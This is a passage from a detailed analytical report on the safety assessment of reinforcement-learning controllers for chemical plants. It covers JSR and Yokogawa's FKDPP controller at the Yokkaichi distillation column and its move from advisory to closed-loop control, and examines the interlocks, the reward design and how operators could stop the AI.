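ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks chose supervised regression, which trains a program on past examples with known results so that it can predict a number. Their AI learns how past process data relate to later quantities such as product properties or flow. It then calculates the operating values that best steady the plant after a disturbance and balance production against energy use.

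Predictions of this kind become unreliable outside the conditions in the training data. If the coldest day in the data was −3°C, the program will still produce a number at −8°C, with nothing to mark it as less reliable. The companies therefore require the AI to indicate when the plant is operating outside the trained range. They also require a limit on the dangerous kind of mistake, where the AI treats unfamiliar conditions as familiar. They do not publish figures for how much time a plant spends outside the trained range or how often the AI fails to detect this. If those figures were 1% of the year (about 88 hours) and 5% of that time, the AI would control the plant in unfamiliar conditions for more than four hours a year without warning anyone.

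The summary also does not explain what happens after the signal. The AI might return control to the operator, hold its last setting, or keep running and show a message on the screen. These responses differ greatly in safety when the AI's output goes straight into plant operation.

The summary of the Yokkaichi case lists no such signal. This may be because an operator was judging every proposal anyway, or because the AI was trained in a simulator, which can generate conditions that have never occurred in the real column. In the subsidy casebook, the companies claim that reinforcement learning lets their AI cope with situations outside past experience. But the AI has been trained only in the conditions that someone chose to simulate, and the simulator is hardest to check where no plant data exist.

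I don't think either reason would justify leaving the signal out of a closed-loop controller. An operator who no longer approves each action would need to know when the AI was in unfamiliar conditions, since that is when an override is most likely to be useful. An operator whose AI only gives advice could use the same information to decide how much to trust a proposal.

The omission may be in the summary rather than the system, since the full assessment may contain more requirements for Yokkaichi. In its headings, the council describes the Yokkaichi requirements as an "example" of how to set quality but does not use that word for ENEOS Corporation.

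ENEOS Corporation classes its alarm target as performance, but the target also bears on safety. HSE wants to know how often control system failures will require the plant's protection to act. The target concerns ordinary DCS alarms and has no number beyond "as close to zero as possible", but it directs attention to how often the plant leaves its normal range. The Yokkaichi case has no equivalent, as its performance target concerns only energy.

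### The completed forms and the missing levels

The summary condenses longer records. Companies carried out the assessments and recorded them on the Guidelines' form, according to a Japanese outline of the revision on the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's website. The Liaison Council states in its Japanese edition of the summary that it has published the seven completed forms separately, under the title 信頼性評価実用例実施記録. METI's report lists the forms and English translations among the material due on the council's website in March 2021. In a notice of 30 March 2021, the FDMA directed fire departments to the same website for the revised Guidelines and related material.

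Searches in Japanese and English did not find the forms, so this report does not include the risk avoidance levels for Yokkaichi and ENEOS Corporation or the reasons for them. It is also unknown whether the companies blanked out any values. The council describes the forms as public, so the failed searches do not show that the companies withheld anything.

Even the summary leaves out numbers. In a case on pipe corrosion, the engineering company JGC prints a circle in place of the required hours of warning. The Yokkaichi and ENEOS cases use phrases such as "a certain level" instead of numbers. A plant owner may have good commercial reasons for withholding these values, but outsiders cannot check whether an AI met a target if its value is not published.

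In the council's general example, an AI that proposes operating values gets a level between 0 and 0.2. Yokkaichi resembles that example, so a level in this range would be unsurprising, but the companies' own reasoning could have led to a different level. The summary gives a small clue to their reasoning. Yokogawa entered only dashes under risk avoidance for its catalyst project, but it and JSR entered two requirements for Yokkaichi, so they evidently thought a wrong value could affect safety there.

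ENEOS Corporation's level is harder to guess. No person approves the AI's output, which puts the case in the strictest column of the Guidelines' table and could require a SIL assessment. But the company's diagram shows interlocks and safety valves, which might lower the level, possibly to 0, if the company could prove they were reliable. The completed form should show which approach the company took. Readers would learn more about assessing a closed-loop controller from this form than from the Yokkaichi one, which concerns an AI that gives advice.

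The Yokkaichi form would still be valuable, particularly for the note the council recommends on how the level might rise if the companies later automate the operator's check. Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC published a similar note in the summary for their AI, which sorts photographs of pipes by corrosion. They explained how the rating of human protection would change if staff stopped checking the pipes the AI marks as sound. The Yokkaichi slides have no such note, although automatic control was the project's declared aim and the AI took direct control of the valves ten months later.

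### Looking for the hazard review

One way to test whether the Yokkaichi summary is a hazard review is to try to fill in a HAZOP row from it. The deviation might be "more level". The summary mentions operating conditions beyond the safety specifications, but it does not name a level, pressure or temperature that could go too high or too low. For the cause, it says that some parts of the process are vulnerable to disturbances, but it does not connect a particular disturbance with a wrong output from the AI.

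The consequence column is empty, and the slides do not mention flooding, a release of butadiene, a fire or an injury. The safeguards column has two entries, the range limit and the operator's judgement. The slides list no actions and nobody responsible for them.

The Yokkaichi slides do not specify which protective equipment the column had. Their diagram of surrounding systems has boxes for an external safety mechanism and independent safety systems, but both contain only the council's standard examples, such as rule-based monitoring, interlocks and alarms. Other companies adapted these boxes. JGC entered its existing corrosion calculation as the external mechanism, and Chiyoda and Seibu Oil named their alert and shutdown systems. ENEOS Corporation kept the standard text but drew interlocks and safety valves in its overview of the plant.

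The ENEOS slides contain no list of deviations, causes and consequences either. In both cases the companies set quality requirements for a machine-learning component, as the Guidelines call for. JSR's published assessment neither contains nor mentions a HAZOP that covered the AI, though JSR may well have carried one out.

A HAZOP team could still use the requirements. If the range limit is reliable and independent of the AI, the team need not assume that the AI can fully open or close a valve. For the two valves the AI later controlled, the team could start with the four combinations of highest and lowest permitted openings and ask how long the column could stay safe in each. It would then need to consider slow swings between those extremes. All of this requires the actual limits, which Yokogawa and JSR must have known but the summary omits.

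## From advice to direct control, 2021 to January 2022

The assessment published in March 2021 describes a controller that advised operators. On 17 January 2022 the controller began to move the two valves at Yokkaichi itself. Before that, JSR and Yokogawa had trained it on a simulator, reviewed its behaviour, and then had operators type its values into the DCS for about six months. The strength of these steps as evidence that direct control was safe depends partly on how the controller had learned.

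### How FKDPP learns to move a valve

In *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020) used Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (KDPP), the method from which FKDPP was developed, to keep the bottom tank of a three-tank Yokogawa training rig 30% full. A pump lifts water to the top tank, and the water runs down through the middle tank to the bottom one. A single valve sets the flow into the top tank. Controlling the level by hand is difficult because a valve movement takes time to affect the bottom tank.

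Every two seconds the program changes the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. It then receives a reward that depends on the level $L$ of the bottom tank:

$$R = 0.1\,(30 - |L - 30|)$$

The reward is 3 on target, 2 when the level is ten points too high or too low, and −4 when the tank is full. The program's rule for choosing a step is its policy, $\pi$. The best policy earns the most reward in the long run, which Takami and colleagues write as:

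$$V^*(s) = \max_\pi \sum_{a,\,s'} \pi(a|s)\,\tau^a_{ss'}\left(r^a_{ss'} + \gamma V^*(s')\right)$$

Here $s$ is the present state of the tanks, $a$ is a valve step, $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of choosing that step, and $\tau$ is the probability that this step leads to state $s'$. The program counts the immediate reward $r$ plus the value of the next state, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Because later rewards count, the program can learn to start closing the valve before the level reaches its target, as it did in the experiment.

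Training took 30 trials of 200 steps each, about four hours in all. The level did not settle when the program read the sensors once per step, but with four readings per step it settled in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a PID loop. The learned controller was less exact, holding the level at 31.4% on average while PID held it at almost exactly 30%. Takami and colleagues presented these results in September 2020, a month after the Yokkaichi project began, and named safety as a subject for further development.

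The reward bears most directly on safety. In the water experiment, it penalises a level ten points too high as much as a level ten points too low, although the two can have very different consequences in a distillation column. A long period of good control can also outweigh a short period of bad control. Ignoring the discount and the time the tank needs to fill and drain, a controller that stayed on target for 195 steps and had a full tank for five would score 565, more than the 560 for a controller that was always two points off target.

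Developers can correct this with heavier penalties near a dangerous limit. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), the Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan, describing FKDPP in general, explains that developers code boundaries into the program and penalise it as it moves away from the desired result. A penalty teaches a program to avoid a limit, but only a separate cap on the output can guarantee that the command stays within that limit.

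JSR and Yokogawa did not include the Yokkaichi reward in their announcement of the trial. *Apparatus, Method and Computer Readable Medium for Evaluating an Operation Model* (Takami, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2024), a patent owned by Yokogawa, gives an example of a plant's reward. The example weighs an index of energy saving against how far product quality strays from its target range, and has no separate term for approaching a safety limit. Keiichiro Kobuchi, who proposed the Yokkaichi trial to JSR, is one of the inventors. The first application dates from October 2021, three months before the trial, but the patent covers many kinds of plant, so the example may not match the column. A HAZOP team would want the actual formula to see whether the controller would give up energy savings when the level nears a limit.

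The kernel approximation mainly serves learning efficiency. A program cannot store a separate value for every combination of readings, so it estimates the value of a new state from its similarity to states it has already met. A common measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(s,s_i)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert s-s_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This equals 1 for identical states and falls with distance, to about 0.61 at $\sigma$ and 0.01 at $3\sigma$. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) use a faster approximation in a method closely related to FKDPP. On a commercial simulator of a plant making vinyl acetate, a raw material for glues and paints, their method increased output and performed comparably to an advanced model-based controller.

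A kernel could also help with safety. In conditions unlike anything in training, every similarity falls close to zero, and the program has almost no relevant data to base its estimates on. Developers could use this to warn operators. ENEOS Corporation required this kind of signal from its own AI, but the Yokkaichi announcement does not mention one.

"Factorial" refers to how the program handles several valves. With five possible steps per valve, two valves have 25 joint moves and four have 625. If the program chooses for each valve separately, it compares only 10 steps for two valves and 20 for four. *Apparatus, Method, Program, and Recording Medium* (Matsubara, Cui and colleagues, 2021), a patent owned by Yokogawa and the Nara Institute, describes one such arrangement. Each valve can have its own agent, a program that learns by KDPP independently of the other agents. The inventors say this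 is more efficient, because learning everything together can take unrealistically long or fail.

Having each agent learn separately is a safety concern because the valves act on the same column. One agent may open a steam valve while another closes an outlet, and together they may produce the wrong level even if each follows a sensible rule. In the patent's design, an agent can read the positions of valves it does not control, which should help. For Yokkaichi, a reviewer would need to know whether the controller used this option and how the companies tested the two valves together.

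The limit on how far the policy moves at each update is easy to mistake for a safety limit. KDPP measures the change in policy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and holds that change down. In the textbook form of such an update, the new probability of a step depends on the old one and on the step's estimated long-run reward $Q$:

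$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$$

Suppose the five valve steps start out equally likely, +3 looks better than the others by one unit, and $\eta$ is 1. One update raises the probability of +3 from 20% to 40%, whereas a program that always switched to the best-looking step would raise it to 100%. The smaller change keeps a few misleading samples from distorting the policy, and Takami and colleagues value it because the program then needs fewer samples. Small changes still add up, and after five updates in the same direction the probability of +3 is 97%. Limiting each update slows the policy's change during training but does not restrict how far the finished controller may move a valve. The limit would matter more for safety if the controller kept learning in the plant, where a sudden change of policy could surprise the operators.

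In a later paper, *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (2022), Zhu, Takami and colleagues aim to ensure that each new policy improves on the last, even if the developers choose the algorithm's settings badly. They describe this as learning cautiously. How cautious it is depends on the reward, because a policy that saves more energy by running closer to a limit can count as an improvement.

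Fast learning can also mean that training covers fewer operating conditions. Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa, an inventor on the patents, told the trade magazine Hydrocarbon Processing that FKDPP needs only about 30 trials because the company built its knowledge of plant control into the algorithm (*Online Exclusive Technical Q&A*, 2022). The 30 trials with the water tanks amounted to 6,000 valve decisions, and every trial began with an empty bottom tank. If the Yokkaichi trials were similarly few, the developers would have had to deliberately include rare combinations such as cold feed and a rainstorm. Extra trials on a simulator endanger nobody, so fast learning is not a reason to run only 30.

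### From the simulator to the operator's keyboard

The companies trained the controller on OmegaLand, a simulator from a Yokogawa subsidiary. Yokogawa wrote in the 2022 press release that the plant model came from design information, but Control Global reports that the team built it from plant data. Both may be true, since engineers can build a model from drawings and then adjust it to measurements. A model based on drawings alone would describe the column as designed, before years of fouling in the heat exchangers and wear in the valves. If the real column responds more slowly than the simulated one, a controller trained on the simulator may overcorrect. Gopalakrishnan told Chemical Processing that FKDPP does not depend too heavily on the simulator's accuracy, but he gave no figures.

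Engineers then checked the controller's actions, safety and likely energy benefit against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they returned it to training. This is the most specific rejection rule the companies have described.

The rule seems to conflict with the plant staff's praise for valve movements that people would never think of, though perhaps the engineers could explain such movements once they had seen them. Written explanations of a few of them would have helped show what the companies mean by "explainable operation" and how strictly they applied the rule.

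In the press release, the companies list the questions they asked at this stage. With past operating data, they asked whether the control was stable and what kind of control was performed when problems occurred. With real-time data, they asked:

- whether it was stable
- whether product quality was within specification
- whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions

The question about past problems comes closest to a hazard review, because it is about how the column behaves when something goes wrong. A year of records may include several such days, but operators brought the column under control each time, and the worst combinations of conditions may never have occurred.

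JSR was responsible for evaluating safety and validity and for considering which safety systems the plant needed. Yokogawa planned and built the AI system, and the two companies shared the work of connecting it to the DCS. Most of the public account comes from Yokogawa, although JSR was mainly responsible for the safety evaluation.

In the advisory period, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the values they accepted into the DCS. According to Control Global, the period lasted six months. If it continued until the trial, it began around July 2021, after the Liaison Council had published the assessment, and covered summer and early winter but not spring.

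During this period, unlike in the test on past records, the engineers could see how the real column responded to the AI's values. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said that the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. At one decision every 15 minutes, six months would give about 17,500 decisions.

Rejected values never reached the valve, so their effect on the column remained unknown. Readers could learn a great deal about the controller from the number of rejections and the operators' reasons. A 2% rejection rate, for example, would mean about 350 of the 17,500 proposals, or roughly two a day. Neither the press release nor the Control Global article gives the number of rejections.

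Having operators type in the values also changes what is being tested. Plant staff told Yokogawa that a person cannot operate two valves at the same time but FKDPP can. In the advisory period, one valve therefore probably moved slightly before the other, and both moved only after someone had read and considered the proposal. In closed-loop operation, they could move together without that delay. A controller that behaves well at the slower pace will probably behave well at the faster one, but the engineers would need to test this separately, on the simulator or with someone ready to intervene.

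Six months is also too short to establish how often a controller makes dangerous errors. Even if it had made none, the usual statistical rule would show only that the rate was below about six a year, with 95% confidence. To support HSE's figure of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the controller would have to run for about 34 years without one. The same calculation applies to conventional controllers, but their owners can draw on experience from many similar plants.

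Before giving the AI direct control, the companies relied on the plant's existing interlocks, connected the controller to the DCS and planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. In its general description of FKDPP projects, Chemical Processing adds that a plant's technical team checks that the model works correctly with the related safety and alarm systems. This check of connections can show that an alarm still sounds when the AI is running, but not whether the alarm leaves the operator enough time to act.

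### Checks without published pass marks

All the questions in the press release except the one about past problems can be answered yes or no, but a reviewer needs to know the criteria for a yes. "Stable" might mean that the level stayed within two percentage points of its target or within ten, for an hour or for a month. The satisfaction of veteran operators is even harder to define, because one operator might accept a proposal because it looked right and another because it looked harmless. In their accounts of these stages, the companies do not name any test scenarios or say how many versions of the model went back for more training.

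The same patent by Takami and colleagues shows that Yokogawa was working on a more formal approach. The apparatus it describes includes a simulator and a unit that evaluates an operating model, and it can accept a target range for quantities such as product quality. A company that used such ranges could publish them as pass criteria without revealing the algorithm. The patent is not evidence that JSR and Yokogawa evaluated the Yokkaichi controller this way.

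Yokogawa says it used the Guidelines. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, head of its products headquarters, told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* that Yokogawa "also verified the model by referring to" the government's guidelines on AI reliability. The interview is undated but took place after the controller had entered regular use. Tanoguchi did not say when the verification was done or whether the model met the Guidelines' requirements, and he gave no risk avoidance level, criteria or results. He added that companies carry out their own inspections and evaluations, so he was not describing approval by an outside body.

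His statement may refer to the March 2021 assessment, later work or both. If he meant only the assessment, the companies had verified an arrangement that differed from the trial in one important respect.

### What changed when the operator stopped approving each value

The safeguards in the published assessment were a range limit and the operator's judgement. In the trial, rule-based limits still applied and staff could stop the AI, but nobody approved each value before it reached the valve.

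As a hypothetical example of how many errors this approval might stop, suppose one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and operators catch nine out of ten of these. Of 17,500 proposals, about 17 or 18 would be wrong, and about two of those would reach the valve. Without the approval, all of them would. The real catch rate might be higher, or it might fall as operators grew used to accepting the AI's advice. Operators can also mistype a good value, a risk that direct control removes.

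Under the Guidelines, the change moves the controller from the most lenient column of the level-setting table to the strictest. The results for each severity of accident are:

| Worst harm from an error | Advisory operation | Closed-loop operation |
|---|---|---|
| I: death, disabling injury or many serious injuries, or damage of ¥100 million or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| II: other injuries needing medical attention, or ¥10 million or more | 0.2 | SIL assessment |
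| III: scratches, or less than ¥10 million | 0.1 | SIL assessment |
| III′: as III, but easily avoided | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| IV: no injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 |

The required level could therefore have changed, depending on how much harm was still possible after JSR counted the column's independent protection. Butadiene is highly flammable, so an unprotected release could well belong in row I, where both arrangements need a SIL assessment. If JSR could show that the interlocks were reliable enough to rule out injury and direct damage, the case would move to row IV, where the level is 0 with or without an operator's approval.

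Between those extremes, closed-loop operation has stricter requirements than advisory operation. Suppose the interlocks prevent any injury, but flooding could still bend the column's trays, which would cost ¥8 million to repair. In advisory operation, the risk avoidance level would be 0.1, which calls for internal quality level 1. In closed-loop operation, JSR would first need a SIL assessment. If that assigned no safety function to the AI, the risk avoidance level would be 0.2 and the developers would have to meet internal quality level 2. If it assigned the AI a SIL 1 function, the risk avoidance level would be 1.

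In row II the number might stay at 0.2, but only after an assessment that advisory operation did not require. A strict performance target could also hide the difference between advisory operation and direct control, because the target alone can require internal quality level 2. An unchanged quality level would therefore not be evidence that the companies had considered the loss of the operator's approval.

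JSR and Yokogawa could reasonably argue that they learned more from six months of advisory operation than they would have from a second set of forms. The operation gave them evidence from the real column on whether the model responds correctly and steadily, both of which the Guidelines cover. It could not establish the worst harm an error might do if it took effect without an operator's approval, or whether the remaining protection was reliable enough. Those answers have to come from the hazard review and, if one was due, the SIL assessment.

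It is unclear whether the companies reassessed the controller for closed-loop operation. The 2022 press release, Yokogawa's account of the project and the Control Global article do not mention a reassessment, and Tanoguchi's remark is too general to confirm one. The omission is weak evidence that none took place, because these sources are announcements and interviews, and the companies may have kept a technical file private. The full March 2021 form might also have covered the later move to closed-loop operation, in the note that the council recommends.

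## The 35-day trial of 2022: safeguards and the operators' power to stop the AI

The learned controller ran the two valves at Yokkaichi continuously for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators usually adjusted the valves every 15 minutes, so they would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that time. The run ended when the plant shut down for annual maintenance, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa.

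JSR and Yokogawa claim that nobody took control back from the AI and that the column made no off-spec product (product outside its quality specification). Both claims appear in a Control Global article, produced with Yokogawa's support, about Yoshiro Sakura's talk at the 2026 user conference. The companies were slightly more cautious in 2022. In their press release of 22 March, they wrote that the AI needed only monitoring and that "basically, no human intervention was required". Three days later, JSR told a council of officials and companies that nobody had touched the two valves for 35 days, according to the minutes, METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第３回） 議事録* (2022).

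These statements rule out different things. Operators could have left both valves alone and still helped the AI, such as by changing the feed rate, and the word "basically" allows for that. Later accounts omit "basically". Hiroshi Tanoguchi of Yokogawa told Hydrocarbon Processing that the operator "did not need to do anything", and Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Smart control, real impact* that the AI achieved its results without operator intervention. All of them work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC. The government minutes record only what JSR told the meeting, so every version of both claims comes from the plant's owner or the vendor.

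The claim about quality is the firmer of the two, because JSR shipped the product and customers could have complained. The minutes, unlike the press release, report that while operators were still entering the AI's values by hand, JSR found that quality varied and that the liquid level at the bottom of the column swung too much. The companies analysed and improved the model, then started the trial with the version that varied least, although it ran higher in places than the operators had. It still tended to run high during the 35 days, but JSR considered the deviation harmless to quality.

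The minutes do not specify what ran high. If it was the level, the column spent the trial closer to its high-level alarm than it would have under an operator, and good product quality would not show this.

The minutes also give three months for the advisory period, not the six that Sakura mentioned in 2026. Sakura may have included the time spent improving the model. If three months is right, operators made about half as many decisions as the 17,500 estimated earlier, so JSR had weaker evidence before it closed the loop.

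### The safeguards between the AI and the column

In May 2022, Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa told reporters that the companies' procedure for ensuring safety "has worked fine" (Koul, 2022, *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious*). This fairly describes the preparation, but if nobody took over and no interlock had to act, the trial tested the controller far more than the safeguards. The safeguards would then have to be judged by their design, about which the companies have disclosed little.

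According to the minutes, both valves are on the reboiler. One probably controls the supply of waste heat and the other the supply of steam, so an error by the AI would mean too much or too little heat. Too much can raise the pressure and boil away the liquid at the bottom, while too little weakens the boiling and lets liquid build up.

According to Control Global, rule-based limits constrained the AI once it had direct control. Such a limit would stop the AI from fully opening a valve after a software fault, but not from choosing two permitted valve openings that together supply too little heat.

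The companies have not given the limit values in the press release or their interviews, or explained whether the rules also restrict how fast a valve may move. Suppose the permitted range is 20% to 80%. Without a speed limit, one command could move the valve by 60 points. A limit of two points a minute would spread that movement over half an hour, during which an operator might notice it. Small steps can still move a valve quickly if they are frequent. The controller on Yokogawa's water-tank rig, which took steps of up to three points every two seconds, could have moved its valve 60 points in 40 seconds.

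It also matters whether the limits run in the DCS or on the AI's own station. Donepudi and colleagues describe an FKDPP controller that runs on a separate station and exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a communication standard for industrial equipment. JSR and Yokogawa list an OPC package among the trial's equipment, so the arrangement in 2022 was probably similar. Limits in the DCS would still hold if the AI station sent faulty output, whereas limits on the station might fail along with it.

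If the station or the link stops working, the valves receive no new commands. The DCS could then hold the valves at their last opening or move them to a preset one, and a timer could alert the operators that updates had stopped. JSR and Yokogawa do not describe how they planned to respond to AI malfunctions.

The existing alarms in the distributed control system (DCS) remained active. An alarm responds to an abnormal reading whatever caused it, so it can catch errors by the AI that no one foresaw. It cannot move a valve, and it does not sound if its sensor sticks at a normal reading.

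JSR has not published the alarm settings or the number of alarms during the trial. An alarm count would show how often the column left its normal range, even though the product stayed good. ENEOS Corporation reported at the same METI meeting that there were no alarms in a two-day run of its own AI.

The trial relied on the plant's existing interlocks. In a footnote to the press release, JSR and Yokogawa oddly define an interlock as a mechanism that prevents start-up unless certain conditions are met. Such an interlock can keep someone from starting a pump with its outlet closed, but it does not protect a column that is already running and overheating.

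The footnote is probably a simplification for general readers, since a plant that handles butadiene would normally also have interlocks that shut equipment down. The useful one for this trial would cut off the heat at high pressure or an extreme level, even if the AI's settings called for more. Neither company has disclosed whether the column has such an interlock, what reading triggers it or how often technicians test it.

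In their interview with Yokogawa, plant staff mentioned safety instrumentation as a protection. If they meant a safety instrumented system, it could act even if both the AI and the DCS had failed. But it would act only near a dangerous condition, so it would not prevent hours of wasteful operation or the stress of an emergency shutdown.

The staff may instead have meant the interlocks by another name. The press release does not settle this. It mentions that CENTUM VP, the DCS, works with emergency shutdown and fire and gas systems, but only as a general description of the product. The safety functions on this column, their safety integrity levels and their sensors remain undisclosed.

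Staff told Yokogawa that if things went wrong they could "simply stop the AI" and go back to normal DCS operation. For these two valves, that meant an operator typing in the openings. Stopping the AI would therefore return both valves to a person rather than to another automatic controller, probably when the column was behaving strangely.

The valve positions when the operator stops the AI could make the task harder. Suppose the AI has cut the steam from 50% to 30% for a few minutes because it expects more waste heat, and plans to raise it again. The cut alarms an operator, who stops the AI. If the DCS holds the valve at 30%, the column may receive too little heat until the operator corrects it. If the DCS returns the valve to the operator's last manual setting, that setting may be weeks old. The companies have not said which method they used or whether operators practised the handover.

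A failed sensor can weaken several of these safeguards at once. Software can easily reject a temperature reading that drops to zero, but a reading that freezes at a plausible value looks like a well-controlled temperature. The learned controller may keep adjusting the valves for conditions that no longer exist in the column. In the announcements and interviews, the companies do not explain whether the controller would detect the frozen reading, hold the valves still or return control of them to the operator.

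### The calls about stopping the AI

One of the plant staff interviewed by Yokogawa, probably a manager, recalled getting "several calls on my cell phone" during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. The speaker said the operators were a little nervous at first because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa prints this next to an assurance that staff "had no worries at all".

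If no manual takeover occurred in the 35 days, all of these calls ended with the AI still running. The person who answered may have refused, explained the valve movement or left the decision to an operator who then chose to wait. The absence of a takeover therefore depended on people's decisions as well as the AI's performance. A record of the calls, with the state of the column and the answer given, would be more informative than the statement that nobody took over.

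The calls raise doubts about the operators' authority. An operator who can stop the AI with a button may still feel unable to do so without permission, especially during a widely watched experiment. But the operators may have known that they could stop the AI in an emergency, and called only about movements that looked odd rather than dangerous. They may also have wanted a second opinion from someone who knew the model better. It is unclear from the interview which rule they were following.

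The conditions for success may have added pressure to keep the AI running. According to Chemical Processing, the project required at least 30 days entirely under the AI's control before a scheduled shutdown. If those days had to be consecutive and the shutdown date was fixed, any stop between 22 January and 16 February would have ruled out success, because neither the run before the stop nor the run after it could have lasted 30 days. An operator who knew the target would have known that a cautious stop could make the project miss it, though there is no evidence that anyone kept the AI running for this reason.

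A trial plan can reduce this pressure by treating a precautionary stop as a normal event and counting total hours under AI control. It can also give operators written stopping criteria. For example, an operator might have to stop the AI if:

- the level stays more than eight points from its target for five minutes
- two level sensors disagree by more than five points
- either valve moves more than ten points in a minute

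These figures are invented. Under rules like these, an operator could act without calling anyone or judging whether an unfamiliar movement was clever or wrong. Operators would still need permission to stop the AI for reasons no one had written down. JSR and Yokogawa have not published any stopping criteria, though their planned responses to malfunctions may have included some.

A call also takes time. Suppose that a high-level alarm leaves 15 minutes before liquid floods the line from the reboiler. The operator needs five minutes to recognise the problem and three to stop the AI and reset the valves, and the column takes another five to respond. That adds up to 13 minutes, which leaves two to spare. A five-minute call raises the total to 18 minutes, which is too late. If the column instead takes an hour to reach a dangerous state, the same call does no harm and may prevent an unnecessary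 stop. An outsider needs the column's response times to tell which example is closer to the truth.

Koul reports that Kanokogi said at the May 2022 press conference that humans were "still very important" for recovering from unexpected disturbances. He may have been talking about conventional automation, since the press release makes a similar point about PID and APC. If he meant FKDPP, the companies were relying partly on the operators' override to handle such disturbances, and the rules for using it deserved as much attention as the model.

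In the companies' account, the calls came early and trust in the AI then grew. The same speaker told Yokogawa that operators now feel comfortable leaving the valves to FKDPP, and another employee put its reliability at 100%. Masataka Masutani of JSR, who had heard from people in the field, said the project had reduced the burden on operators and motivated staff. Tanoguchi told Hydrocarbon Processing that the companies had reassured the operators by relying on existing interlocks and connecting the AI to the DCS.

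Trust probably grew because operators saw valve movements that looked wrong to them, waited, and found that the column stayed under control. After enough of these episodes, worrying less about the next odd movement is reasonable. The calls also show that people were watching closely during the trial.

But the controller's performance on ordinary days is weak evidence of how it will behave in conditions it has never encountered. Operators who trust it because of that performance may also be slower to override it when necessary. Similarly, an operator who believes that the interlock will catch any error has less reason to step in early, so the interlock may have to act more often.

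### "Never the only safety barrier"

Sakura said the AI was "never the only safety barrier", which is very probably true in the sense he intended. JSR kept other protection in place, and a plant processing butadiene would have needed it long before anyone proposed using AI. Control Global gives two versions of his lesson. In one, AI is a layer within the safety system, and in the other it is part of the control system, not the safety system. The second fits the trial better, because the model could itself cause an accident.

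The trial also had fewer independent barriers than listed safeguards. An alarm protects the column only if an operator responds, and stopping the AI is one way to respond, so the alarm and the override count as one barrier. The interlocks and the safety instrumentation may be the same equipment. The limits on the AI's output are a separate barrier only if they keep working when the AI station fails.

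Even several good barriers do not make the controller's own errors unimportant. Engineers call each occasion on which an interlock has to act a demand. When demands are rare, they estimate the accident rate $f$ by multiplying the demand rate $D$ by the probability $P$ that the interlock fails when needed:

$$f = D \times P$$

Suppose an interlock fails 1 in every 100 times it has to act, and it has to act once every ten years when operators set the valves. The accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year. If the same interlock has to act once a year when the AI sets the valves, the rate is 0.01 a year, ten times as high. JSR could truthfully say in both cases that the AI was not the only barrier.

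The result is worse if the AI and the interlock read the same level sensor. Suppose that one demand in 20 arises because this sensor sticks at a normal reading and misleads the AI. The interlock sees the same normal reading and does not act. These demands, 0.05 a year, all lead to accidents. The other 0.95 a year still meet a working sensor, so the total is:

$$f = 0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0595 \text{ a year}$$

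| Invented case | Demands a year | Accidents a year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators set the valves | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| AI sets the valves; interlock has its own sensor | 1 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| AI sets the valves; interlock shares its sensor | 1 | 0.0595 | 17 years |

Making the interlock's logic and shut-off valve ten times as reliable would lower the last figure only from 0.0595 to about 0.051 a year. A separate sensor would help far more. Chemical Processing reports that ENEOS Materials evaluated the safety and alarm interfaces from the perspective of the AI control system. That was a natural time to look for shared sensors, but the article does not describe what the evaluation covered or found.

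The calculation assumes that the AI causes more demands than the operators did, but it may cause fewer. A controller that never tires or gets distracted may keep the column steadier and catch disturbances earlier. JSR and Yokogawa argue that removing round-the-clock manual control improves safety by preventing human errors. If the AI halved the demands in the first case to 0.05 a year, the accident rate would fall to 0.0005 a year, lower than without the AI.

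This is a serious argument for the project, because people make mistakes when they repeat a task every 15 minutes, day and night, and a steady level normally stays far from its trip point. But the companies have not published a comparison of the AI's demand rate with the operators'. JSR told METI that it had picked the least variable version of the model, but that does not show it was steadier than a person. The level swings during the advisory period show that steady control took work to achieve.

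A controller can also keep the column's level steadier on most days and still cause more demands over a decade. Suppose the AI prevents 80% of the operators' 0.1 demands a year, which is 0.08 a year, or one every twelve and a half years. If its own rare errors cause demands more often than that, the column is less safe than before.

The trial was much too short to show how often demands on the safety system would occur. The chance of seeing none in 35 days is 91% if they occur once a year on average and 99% if they occur once in ten years, so a trial without any demands barely distinguishes the dangerous rate from the safe one.

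Four full years without a demand would be far stronger evidence. The chance of that is about 2% if demands occur once a year on average, but 67% if they occur once every ten years. Sakura said in 2026 that the AI had run for more than four years without model-related problems, but he did not say how often an interlock had acted in that time, or whether the plant would count such an event as a problem with the model.

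## Routine use and changes to the model, 2022 to 2026

The 35-day trial ended with the maintenance shutdown of February 2022. After the restart, the companies let the AI control the valves again for an extended field test of almost a year. On 30 March 2023, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials jointly announced that they had agreed to adopt FKDPP officially at the plant (Yokogawa, 2023). When Yoshiro Sakura spoke at the 2026 user conference, the column had been under AI control for more than four years.

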